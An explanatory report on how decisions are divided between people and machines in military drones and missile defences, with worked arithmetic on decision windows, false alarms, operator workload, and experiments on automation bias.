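# Autonomy and human control in military unmanned systems and missile defence

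## How weapons share decisions between people and machines

An unmanned system is an aircraft, vehicle or vessel with no crew aboard. Operators steer some of them by radio from a distance; others follow a programmed route, and some carry sensors and software that can recognise a target. Air and missile defences are the radars, computers and launchers that protect a ship, base or city against aircraft, missiles and, increasingly, drones. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, cite an estimate that 89 states operate such defences. In both fields, machines have taken over work from pilots, gunners and radar plotters, and governments have argued for well over a decade about how far that should go.

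Human control here means a person's practical ability to understand, decide, limit and stop a use of force. The engagement sequence consists of detecting an object, tracking it, identifying it, deciding what to do about it, firing, and checking the result. A machine can do one of these steps alone while a person does the next.

### One missile battery and one attack drone

Bode and Watts describe four main parts of a missile battery: radars, some to search and track and others to direct the interception; a command module, the computer that turns radar data into possible points of interception; launchers; and the interceptors they fire. An attack drone is simpler. AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a one-way attack drone that can circle while its operator searches. The operator piloted earlier versions and gave up control only for the final dive, according to *The Pentagon’s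 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 essay in Just Security.

| Step | Missile battery in manual mode | Switchblade 600, earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Search radar picks up an object | Operator flies the drone and watches its camera picture |
| Track | Computer calculates course and speed | Operator keeps the object in view |
| Identify | Computer compares the track with approved engagement zones; crew consult their rules of engagement | Operator judges by eye |
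| Decide | Computer ranks the threats; operator authorises launch | Operator selects the target |
| Fire | Launcher releases an interceptor and radar directs it | Software steers the final dive |
| Check | Radar and crew assess whether it hit | A second drone or an observer has to look |

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when a crew may use force. Many batteries, including the American Patriot, also have an automatic mode. Switching to it changes the "decide" row but not most of the others. In this mode, the computer fires on whatever meets its programmed criteria, while the operator watches and can abort.

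In the battery, people act late in the sequence, after radar and computer have found, tracked and ranked the objects on the screen, so an operator who authorises a launch is judging a picture assembled by software. The Switchblade operator acts early, finding and identifying the target by eye before software takes control for the last seconds. Bode and Watts observe that the usual description of a battery operator's job assumes that the operator understands the situation well enough, and knows enough about how the command module selects and ranks threats, to question its choice. In their view, crews do not always have both kinds of knowledge, even in manual mode.

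### Three categories, and the loop

The Pentagon sorts weapons by who picks the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which most people call by its number, Directive 3000.09, has three categories. (A White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute; no newer text appears to be public.)

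A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but its design lets a person step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, so having a person at the screen does not take a weapon out of the autonomous category. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 definition dropped the word "human" before "operator", but that the glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system.

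Public debate mostly uses a different set of terms, based on the idea of a loop. The idea comes from the US Air Force officer John Boyd, who described decisions in combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the two sets of terms. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, since it engages only targets that a person has selected. A supervised autonomous weapon has a human on the loop, who monitors it and can halt it. With an unsupervised autonomous weapon, the human is out of the loop. The loop terms are only glosses, and "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, as Gregory Allen pointed out in 2022 in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

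The categories do not match exactly in one case, where the machine picks out a target but a person must approve before it fires. Bode and Watts, who use a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, call this "on the loop", while Just Security calls it "in the loop". The Pentagon's definition agrees with Just Security's, because it allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets and cue them to an operator, so long as the operator keeps the decision to select. Bode and Watts classify it more strictly because they argue that when a battery runs at machine speed, the required approval becomes in practice a time-limited veto. Both can be right about the same weapon, since the Pentagon is classifying its design and Bode and Watts are describing how it is operated.

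Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on the meaning of "specific target group". The directive's glossary gives as examples a particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular formation of tanks, and it excludes a general class of target, such as one model of tank. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to look for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is no longer clear that a person selected what they hit, and the weapon may have changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous in mid-flight with no change to its software.

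### Harpy, Altius and the mode of use

The Harpy is an Israeli drone that could hunt radars by itself from the early 1990s. CSIS says that in autonomous mode it loiters over a region for up to nine hours while its receiver waits for emissions that match an onboard library of enemy radars. When it finds a match, it homes in on the source and attacks without anyone approving the target. The people who launch it choose a place and a set of radar types, and the Pentagon's glossary says a set of types is not a specific target group. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, openly acknowledges that it is an autonomous weapon, while Just Security says it "arguably" is. Selecting targets this way does not require machine learning, because ordinary software can compare a signal with a list.

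Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones use the American company's Lattice software to recognise and track targets and to coordinate with one another as a swarm. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop". In a 2023 interview reported by Just Security, however, the company's chief executive said that once an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator must still make the final call to engage or abort. If so, the Altius could work as an autonomous weapon but runs as a semi-autonomous one. The evidence is thin, since both descriptions come from the manufacturer and do not quite agree, though they may describe different settings.

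The older and cruder drone is therefore the more autonomous one, so technical sophistication is a poor guide to autonomy. So is the way a weapon finds its target. Some homing missiles switch on their seekers only after launch and then lock on to a suitable object in view. The Department of Defense still calls them semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the likelihood that the only targets in the seeker's view are the ones they selected. If a crew fired the same missile into a stretch of sea without knowing what ships were there, it would be doing something close to what the Harpy does. Hardware limits what a weapon can do alone, but how much it does alone within that limit depends on settings, procedures and what the crew knew when they fired. Hardly any of that is visible from outside. An investigator with the wreck of an Altius might work out what its software was able to do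 and still struggle to learn whether anyone had given consent.

(For approval purposes the Pentagon takes the cautious line and treats a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous.)

### Identifying friends, and losing the link

A radar echo does not show an object's nationality, so a battery's crew or computer has to get that information from another source before the battery fires. There are two common ways to do this.

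Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio exchange in which the battery transmits a question and a friendly craft's transponder sends back the correct reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the craft is friendly, but a missing reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, because there are many other possible reasons for silence. The transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with an expired code. Airliners do not carry military codes, and a small drone may have no transponder at all. Jamming, which is radio interference that blocks links, navigation or sensors, can also prevent the exchange.

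Procedural identification is based on how a craft flies. Commanders assign friendly traffic certain corridors, altitudes and times, and any craft that keeps to them counts as friendly. Bode and Watts describe a similar check in the battery's own computer, which compares each track with approved engagement zones based on data about the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft. The method needs no equipment on board, which suits cheap drones, but everyone's plans must be correct and up to date. If a friendly drone is due to pass through a corridor between 14:00 and 14:10 and a headwind delays it by a quarter of an hour, the corridor will have closed and the drone will look like an intruder on the screen. An enemy who learns where the corridors are can also fly down one.

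Jamming can also cut the radio connection between a drone and its operator, as can terrain, distance or an equipment fault. Engineers call this a lost link. Nobody can send the drone orders once the link is lost, so someone has to decide beforehand what it will do.

A drone that loses its control link may return to its launch point or another fixed place, circle, land where it is, or continue its mission. Returning saves the aircraft if it can still navigate, but any jamming that cut the link may also have blocked satellite navigation. It also sends a silent drone towards its own side's air defences, possibly off schedule, so the crews there need to know the lost-link route in advance. Circling allows time for the signal to come back, but only while the fuel or battery lasts. Landing ends the flight predictably but can let the enemy capture the drone.

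An armed drone that loses its communications link can continue in two ways. It can keep pursuing a target that a person has already selected, as the Switchblade 600's terminal guidance allows, in which case it remains a semi-autonomous weapon. If it goes on searching and selects a target itself, it becomes an autonomous weapon at that point, even if it was semi-autonomous at take-off. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U can do this. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive has no such clause. Its nearest equivalent is a general rule that a weapon unable to complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end the engagement or get further input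 from an operator, and a weapon that has lost its link can only end the engagement.

Losing the radio link is most serious for supervised weapons, which differ from other autonomous weapons in that an operator can intervene. The operator of a distant drone can intervene only through that link, so if it fails, the drone becomes unsupervised unless it is programmed to hold fire. The problem is much smaller for a ship's guns, which are connected by cable to a crew a few decks away.

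### Why missile defences came first

Crews share decisions with machines mostly because they cannot choose when an attack comes, as when missiles are fired at a ship, and may have little time to respond. Bode and Watts trace the change to the years between the world wars, when faster aircraft began to leave gunners less time to work out where to aim. Machines first took over the calculations. The US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight of the Second World War corrected for the distance a target would travel before the shell arrived, while the gunner still followed the aircraft and fired. Radar gave earlier warning but left the decisions to people. In the Battle of Britain, headquarters staff filtered and plotted the reports by hand before passing them to the fighter squadrons.

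That arrangement no longer worked against supersonic aircraft and guided missiles. In 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying anti-ship missiles, and navies concluded that they could not react fast enough to the threat. In response, the United States developed the Phalanx, a gun with its own radar that can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile in automatic mode. It entered service at the end of the 1970s. By 2017 its makers had produced more than 850 for over twenty states.

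Defence was easier to automate for other reasons too. A battery mostly stays where it is or rides on a vehicle with a driver, so engineers could concentrate on targeting instead of navigation. The target is also unusually simple to describe to a computer. An object coming straight at a ship at missile speed is nearly always a missile, whereas a truck on a road might be anyone's. Defensive systems also usually destroy munitions with nobody in them. The Harpy is an attack weapon, but its targets are radars, which it can recognise by their transmissions. That probably explains how a drone of the early 1990s could be automatic at all.

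Because of this history, defensive systems are treated more leniently than other autonomous weapons. CSIS describes missile defence systems as broadly accepted autonomous weapons that dozens of militaries use. The Pentagon exempts operator-supervised weapons from its special senior review when they locally defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against attacks too sudden or too numerous to handle otherwise. The exemption applies only if they target equipment, not people. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that systems such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control. It noted that they operate within tight limits, target munitions and let a human override them.

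Bode and Watts think this is far too generous. They studied 28 air defence systems and several cases in which such systems had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They concluded that each new automatic function had moved operators further from active control towards passive supervision, until it seemed normal for operators to have a small role that was impossibly hard to perform. Their objection has force because the simple description of the target sometimes fails. A fast object on a radar screen may be a passenger aircraft rather than a missile.

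### Control over a shot and control set beforehand

People can control a weapon at the moment of firing, by approving or rejecting a specific target, and earlier, by setting the conditions under which it may fire. These conditions are the area it covers, how long it stays active, which types of target it may attack and which rules of engagement apply. People control a Harpy in autonomous mode only through conditions set in advance, while a Switchblade operator has both kinds of control.

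A parliamentary answer in Britain shows how easily approval of an automatic mode can be mistaken for approval of each shot. In November 2014 Lord Astor of Hever said that the Phalanx gun could acquire its own targets but that a human had to authorise weapons release. British military doctrine of 2017 said the gun could destroy incoming rockets in an automatic mode, within "very limited parameters". Bode and Watts quote both statements, which are compatible if authorising release can mean putting the gun into automatic mode. But the person would then be authorising the gun to fire under set conditions, and a listener in Parliament could easily have thought that a sailor approved each burst.

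American policy is fairly open about accepting human control that is set in advance. The Congressional Research Service explains that "human judgment over the use of force" does not require manual control of the weapon, but refers to broader human decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. There is a decent case for this, because someone who sets a narrow area and a short period, with time to think and good intelligence, may exercise better judgment than someone who has a few seconds to approve a target on a screen. Limits set in advance may be the only workable control for a gun that has to stop a missile.

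Limits on target type, area and duration work only while conditions stay as the planner expected. A limit on target type does not help if the sensor misidentifies the target, and a limit on area does not protect a friendly craft that strays in. Duration matters because the longer a weapon operates after the last human decision, the more time there is for conditions to change. A Phalanx crew that switches to automatic mode as a missile approaches is acting on information a few seconds or minutes old, whereas a Harpy can still be flying nine hours after a person last assessed the area below it.

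Bode and Watts therefore refuse to let limits on design and use outweigh what the operator can do at the moment of use. Besides the ability to abort, they set three conditions for the operator, who must understand how the system chooses targets and where it is known to go wrong, understand the situation outside, and be able to scrutinise the system's choice instead of trusting it. A crew can meet the first condition in training, but the other two must be met during the engagement, and they take time.

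## How much time and certainty an operator has

An object's time to impact is its distance divided by its speed. The crew's decision window is what remains after subtracting the time the radar and computer need to detect and track the object and the time an interceptor needs to reach it. The window is usually shorter still, because debris from a missile that breaks up a few hundred metres from a ship can still hit the ship, so the interception has to happen farther out.

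Take an object first seen at distance R and closing at speed v. Detection and tracking take t seconds, and an interceptor with average speed u has to meet the object at distance d. Then:

window = (R − d)/v − t − d/u

The three cases below are illustrative and use round numbers rather than measurements of real weapons. They assume average interceptor speeds of 70 metres a second against the drone, 600 against the sea-skimming missile and 1,000 against the ballistic missile.

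| Illustrative case | Time to impact | Safety distance | Detection and tracking | Interceptor's flight | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at 50 m/s, seen at 5 km, stopped 1 km out | 100 s | 20 s | 20 s | 14 s | 46 s |
| Sea-skimming missile at 300 m/s, seen at 25 km, stopped 5 km out | 83 s | 17 s | 10 s | 8 s | 48 s |
| Ballistic missile at 2 km/s, tracked at 100 km, stopped 20 km out | 50 s | 10 s | 10 s | 20 s | 10 s |

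In the first two cases the crew have about 45 seconds, perhaps enough to check a flight plan or call a neighbouring unit. In the third they have 10 seconds, enough to accept or refuse the computer's recommendation but hardly enough to question it. The drone flies at a sixth of the sea-skimmer's speed, but the crew have no more time to respond to it because the radar detects it at a fifth of the distance.

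The window also shrinks by a much larger proportion than the warning time. If the ship's radar first detects the missile at 12.5 km, the time to impact halves, from 83 seconds to 42, but the window falls from 48 seconds to about 7 because the other subtractions stay the same. If the drone is first detected at 2.5 km, the subtractions add up to more than the 50 seconds available, so the crew would have to accept a closer interception even if they decided instantly.

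Leaving time for a second shot also shortens the window. If the ship's crew want to see whether the first interceptor has hit before they fire another, and need five seconds to judge it, the first interception has to happen about 9 km out instead of 5 km, and the window drops from 48 seconds to 28.

These figures are the longest a person could take before approving a shot. But unless its designers build in a delay, a battery in automatic mode can fire as soon as it has a good enough track, and the operator may have only a few seconds to object.

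### Interception during powered ascent

Physicists have done this subtraction much more carefully for an extreme case, a nuclear-armed missile that a defence tries to destroy while its engines are still burning. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines whether the United States could stop intercontinental missiles from North Korea. Such a missile would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, but its engines burn for only the first three to five. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and spends less than a minute falling through the atmosphere. Intercepting the missile while its engines burn could stop every warhead on it at once and protect a very large area, but the defence can then use only the first few of the 40 minutes.

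The study uses models of two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18. A firing solution is a prediction of a missile's path that is good enough to aim an interceptor.

| Seconds after launch | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 | 30 |
| Computer has a firing solution | 65 | 45 |
| Last useful moment to intercept | 260 | 145 |
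| Engines burn out | 289 | about 170 |
| *Time left for the interceptor's flight* | *195 s* | *100 s* |

The last useful moment for an intercept comes before the engines stop, because the missile may already have enough speed to carry its warhead to an American city while they are still burning. Waiting longer would also help the defence little against the Hwasong-15, since an interceptor fired from the sea would be chasing the missile inland from behind. The American Physical Society's *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025) sets out the subtractions that give the flight times in the last row, 260 minus 65 and 145 minus 45.

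The figures include no time for a person to decide, because they assume that the defence fires as soon as it has a firing solution, or "almost automatically", as the American Physical Society puts it. The Society calls any extra time after the first estimate of the missile's path "decision time". Someone could use it to work out whether the object is an intercontinental missile, some other missile or a deception, and whether the defence's own equipment is working properly. The Society says about 30 seconds would typically be desirable for this.

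Those 30 seconds reduce the time the interceptor has to fly. For an interceptor that reaches 5 km a second, they shorten the range at which it can catch a Hwasong-15 by about 120 km and a Hwasong-18 by about 135 km, or at least 4 km for each second. Ships or drones carrying the interceptors would have to stay perhaps 100 to 200 km off the coast to be safe, so they have little distance to spare. On the favourable assumption that North Korean defences reach only 100 km out to sea, the American Physical Society found one very small area from which an interceptor could arrive in time to stop a Hwasong-18 heading towards Los Angeles. Allowing 30 seconds to decide eliminates that area. For a Hwasong-18 heading towards Boston, there was no such area even with no decision time.

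Interceptors in orbit would avoid the problem of the coast, but they circle the Earth, so the defence needs enough of them that one is always within reach. Against a single Hwasong-15, it would need at least 400 interceptors with no decision time and 500 with 30 seconds. Against a single Hwasong-18, which burns faster, it would need 1,600 with no decision time and 3,600 with 30 seconds, more than twice as many. Against ten Hwasong-18s launched together, the figures are about 16,000 and 36,000. All these figures rest on optimistic assumptions, including perfectly reliable interceptors and no attempt to protect Alaska or the northern cities.

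A mistake would be serious because many interceptions would take place over China, hundreds of kilometres inside its border, and spent stages and interceptors that missed would fall in China or Russia. The defence would have to distinguish a threatening launch from other events with very high confidence, in the seconds when the least information is available. Better sensors and machine learning might allow more time, but the physicists say nobody has yet quantified how much.

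People therefore have to make most decisions about an ascent-phase shot beforehand. Commanders can choose when the automatic setting is on, which launch areas and directions count as threatening, how many interceptors to commit to each missile, and which places to protect. A Hwasong-15 flying towards Los Angeles could drop its warhead on the Aleutian Islands unless the defence stops it by 260 seconds into its flight. A defence that protected only the lower 48 states could wait until 285 seconds, which would give the operator up to 25 more seconds to decide. The size of an orbiting fleet also has to be decided long in advance, because the system would take a decade or more to build, and it determines whether an officer has half a minute to decide or no time at all.

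General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, the missile shield that the United States is planning, told Defense Daily that he wants operators to be able to select how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated". In September 2026 he said that command could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerates, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*. Gopalaswamy and Dant support the programme and see no time for a human decision on each shot. A surprise launch would by definition come in peacetime, when a human might still be in the loop. If the builders put only enough interceptors in orbit for instant firing, a crew who stop to think may find that none can still reach the missile. They would then have to rely on intercepting it later in space, during the 20 to 30 minutes when a person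 does have time to decide.

### Rare enemies and false alarms

Even a crew with plenty of time must judge how likely an alarm is to be correct, which depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft there are for each hostile one. Suppose a battery's screen shows 4,000 friendly tracks for every hostile one, and the computer raises an alarm for 95% of hostile tracks and 0.1% of friendly ones. Out of 4,001 tracks, it will flag on average 0.95 hostile tracks and 4 friendly ones, so about four in five alarms will be false.

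Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

P(hostile | alarm) = (0.95 × 1) / (0.95 × 1 + 0.001 × 4,000) = 0.95 / 4.95 ≈ 19%

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% means that 0.1% of friendly tracks set off an alarm, not that 99.9% of alarms are right. The operator needs to know how many of the alarms come from friendly tracks. Even if the computer caught every hostile track, the share of alarms that are hostile would rise only from 19% to 20%. To raise that share to 95% while detection stays at 95%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 80,000 friendly tracks.

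The same arithmetic applies to identification friend or foe. The odds against an aircraft in this airspace being hostile are 4,000 to 1. If 2% of friendly aircraft fail to answer, the odds against an aircraft that doesn't reply being hostile are still 80 to 1.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. It compared some 41,000 coalition sorties, each a single flight by one aircraft, with nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, which is closer to 4,600 to 1. But one sortie could produce many radar tracks. About 60 batteries were deployed, and several could see the same aircraft, each more than once, so the Board estimated that possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. The ratio therefore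 shows how heavily friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles, but it can't be used as the prior odds in Bayes' rule, which should be based on radar tracks.

The Patriots' error rate was clearly below 0.1%. At 0.1%, with one judgment per sortie and a shot for every alarm, they would have fired at about 41 friendly aircraft. The Board describes two such incidents, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. But the Patriots engaged only nine real missiles, so those two incidents make up nearly a fifth of all engagements. The share of wrong shots was high despite the very low error rate because there were so few real missiles to engage.

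The Board thought that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but suited this war poorly. The example above supports this view. With ten friendly tracks per hostile one instead of 4,000, the same software would be right in 99% of its alarms. So a crew cannot carry over their trust in a machine from one campaign to another, or from an exercise full of simulated missiles to a night when nearly all the aircraft overhead are friendly.

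The Board proposed more operator involvement and control. How much that helps depends on what the operator can see. Suppose that a second check passes 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly passes 1% of the friendly tracks already flagged as hostile. The four false alarms then fall to 0.04, and about 96% of the remaining alarms are hostile. This calculation holds only if the two checks fail for different reasons. An operator who looks at the same display, fed by the same radar and the same silent transponder, will tend to repeat the computer's mistake. Bayes' rule can handle such correlated errors, but only if the strength of the correlation is known, and multiplying the two error rates together assumes that there is none. The Board's findings suggest that crews had few independent sources. The identification system performed "very poorly", data links between the defences were missing or weak,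 and a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Board therefore also called for repairs to the identification system, a better shared picture of the air and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

Correlation also concentrates false alarms on particular aircraft. The simple calculation spreads them evenly over the traffic, but a faulty transponder stays faulty for the whole flight home. An aircraft that looks hostile to one battery may therefore look hostile to the next five, and each crew may take the others' alarms as confirmation.

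### One operator, many drones

An operator in charge of several drones has to divide the available time among them. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure of how far one person's attention can stretch. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once, is then:

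fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The "plus one" is the robot the operator is currently dealing with. Suppose 100 armed drones each need one 20-second decision from an operator every 10 minutes. Each drone can operate alone for 580 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, so the fan-out is 580/20 + 1, or 30, and 100 drones need about 3.3 operators. Counting the work directly gives the same answer, because 100 decisions of 20 seconds each add up to 2,000 seconds of work every 600 seconds.

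Even 3.3 people is too low, since that figure assumes they make decisions without a pause. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within that limit takes five people for the 100 drones. A person can also solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two requests arrive together, one has to wait. If requests arrive at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 23 seconds when an operator is busy 70% of the time, which is longer than the decision itself, and about a minute and a half at 90%.

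Cummings and Mitchell put waiting into the fan-out formula by adding it to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of 20 seconds, the fan-out in the example drops from 30 to 15.5, and the 100 drones need seven operators. Cummings and Mitchell tested the revised formula on 12 people, each supervising four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. The 36% reduction came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The largest source of delay was operators not noticing that a drone needed them. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version of the software. Cummings and Mitchell offer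 the revised formula as an upper limit, not a forecast.

Newer work also lowers the estimates. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. The wider the gap between the two, the further the real fan-out falls below the theoretical one. In their study, the two most common models both overestimated how many robots a person could run.

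All these formulas assume an average workload, which an attack seldom produces. If the 100 drones reach the same town together and all send requests at once, five operators have 20 requests each, and the last drone gets its answer after 400 seconds. The problem is worse for a defence. If 100 attacking drones arrive together and the crew must approve each shot within the 46-second window from the first table, each operator can finish only two 20-second decisions. The defence therefore needs 50 operators, most of whom would be idle for the rest of the day.

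Engineers can shorten the queue. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), each robot decides whether to join the queue for the operator's help or carry on alone and risk failure. This cut the team's idle time by up to 68%, compared with having every robot wait its turn. The method suits the paper's intended uses, environmental monitoring and search and rescue, but an armed drone that did not join the queue would have to abandon its target or attack without the operator's consent.

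The other way is to ask less of the operator. In the OFFSET programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, teams tested large swarms of air and ground vehicles at urban training sites. One team designed its system so that a single operator could deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles, although its final fleet had 183, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team that set out to show one person commanding more than 150 vehicles through mission-level objectives. If each vehicle needed a 20-second consent every 10 minutes, a fleet of 183 would need about six people working without a break. One person could plausibly command this many vehicles by setting objectives for the group, but these ratios don't show how many weapons one person could approve shot by shot.

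Fan-out also does not measure the quality of decisions. If the operators in the example spend 5 seconds on each request instead of 20, the fan-out rises from 30 to 120 and one person can serve all 100 drones. By this measure the team is four times as efficient, even if no one is still judging the targets.

### Deception

In the calculations so far, distances, error rates and request rates depend only on the equipment, but an enemy can change all of them. The American Physical Society considered only countermeasures that armed forces have deployed in the past 60 years and that North Korea could probably manage. They include decoy rockets, evasive manoeuvres and launching several missiles almost together. Launch timing makes a large difference because orbiting interceptors move on and others replace them within about 200 seconds, so a defence could treat launches spaced further apart than that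 as separate attacks. An attacker who knows this has a strong reason to launch all its missiles at once.

An enemy can also make error rates higher in combat than they were in trials. The 95% detection rate in the Bayes example assumes that hostile aircraft behave as they did when engineers tested the computer. If an enemy finds a flight path that makes half of its aircraft look friendly, detection falls to 50%, and the share of alarms caused by hostile aircraft drops from 19% to 11%. The crew would probably not know that either number had changed.

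Cheap decoys can use up both interceptors and an operator's attention. If each decoy needs a 20-second decision, 50 of them take up nearly 17 minutes of one person's time. A crew who expect decoys will also want longer to examine each object. In an ascent-phase defence, this examination is one of the main uses for the 30 seconds of decision time, but the fastest-burning missiles do not allow that long.

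## Experiments on people supervising automated weapons

Operators who have time to question a machine's advice may still accept it without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject advice they should have followed. Both are easier to measure in an experiment than in combat, because the researchers know the right answer and decide in advance when the machine will be wrong.

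### Random advice about whether to fire

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a simulated drone. In each of 12 trials, the participant saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Before the trials, the researchers showed participants images of civilians, including children, and of damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect civilians simply by never firing.

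The robot disagreed with half of the participants' first answers, regardless of whether those answers were right, so its opinion gave no indication of which were correct. It had told participants that it could be mistaken and that the decision was theirs. Participants did not find out during the task whether their answers had been correct.

| | Students in a laboratory (135) | American adults online (423) |
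|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept it when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against their first identification in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The falls in accuracy of 18 and 24 percentage points apply only to trials in which the robot disagreed with the participant. Participants rarely changed an answer when the robot agreed, so the loss over all 12 trials was about half as large. On the trials with disagreement, a student who always ignored the robot would have stayed at about 72% accuracy, and one who always deferred to it would have ended at about 28%. The students' accuracy fell about two-fifths of the way down that range, while the online group's fell about four-fifths of the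 way down the equivalent range for that group.

Participants were more likely to keep their first answer if it was right or if they were confident in it. Those who kept it had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, against 49 for those who changed. Participants were also less willing to switch from "ally" to "enemy" than the other way round, which led Holbrook and colleagues to suggest that people may resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold back. Students who switched were no more confident afterwards than before, so they seem to have accepted the robot's answer without being convinced by it.

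The researchers found no difference in influence between a life-sized robot in the room and one projected on a screen, though they had expected the one in the room to have more. In the online experiment, people changed their minds in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot, 68.9% with a talking machine, and 65.1% with a silent machine that put its answer in a text box. The text box is much closer to what a weapon operator would see.

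Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If they believed those ratings, changing their answers made sense, because someone who expects to be right 65% of the time should defer to an adviser who is right 80% of the time. But they misjudged the robot's ability, which they had almost no evidence to assess. A trained crew would usually have test results and some memory of past alarms.

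The robot disagreed at random, so the experiments show that its disagreement caused the reversals. They included no human adviser for comparison, so they don't show whether participants trusted the machine in particular or would have listened to any second opinion. The participants also had no military training, no real fear and no superior waiting for an answer. Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures and call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

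### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) did include a human adviser in their experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which *International Studies Quarterly* published in 2024. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then completed ten trials in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to identify it.

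After each answer in these trials, participants usually received advice and could change their answers. The researchers described the adviser as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They randomised these descriptions and whether the advice was right. Participants followed the human more often when the adviser was described as well tested, but preferred the algorithm when it was described as still in testing.

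Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice, counting advice that agreed with them. The rates in Holbrook's two experiments are about 30% and 35% when counted the same way, so the results differ less than the headline rates do.

For their main finding, Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, experience of using it and familiarity with it from news and conversation into one score. People with the lowest scores switched to the AI's answer 20% of the time. This rate peaked at 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% among people with the highest scores. The rise and fall was steepest for familiarity alone, where the rate went from 19% to 29% and then to 22%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

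The experiment does not establish that a course on AI would make an operator more careful. Participants' background in AI was not randomly assigned, so people with high scores may differ from the rest in other ways. The top end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

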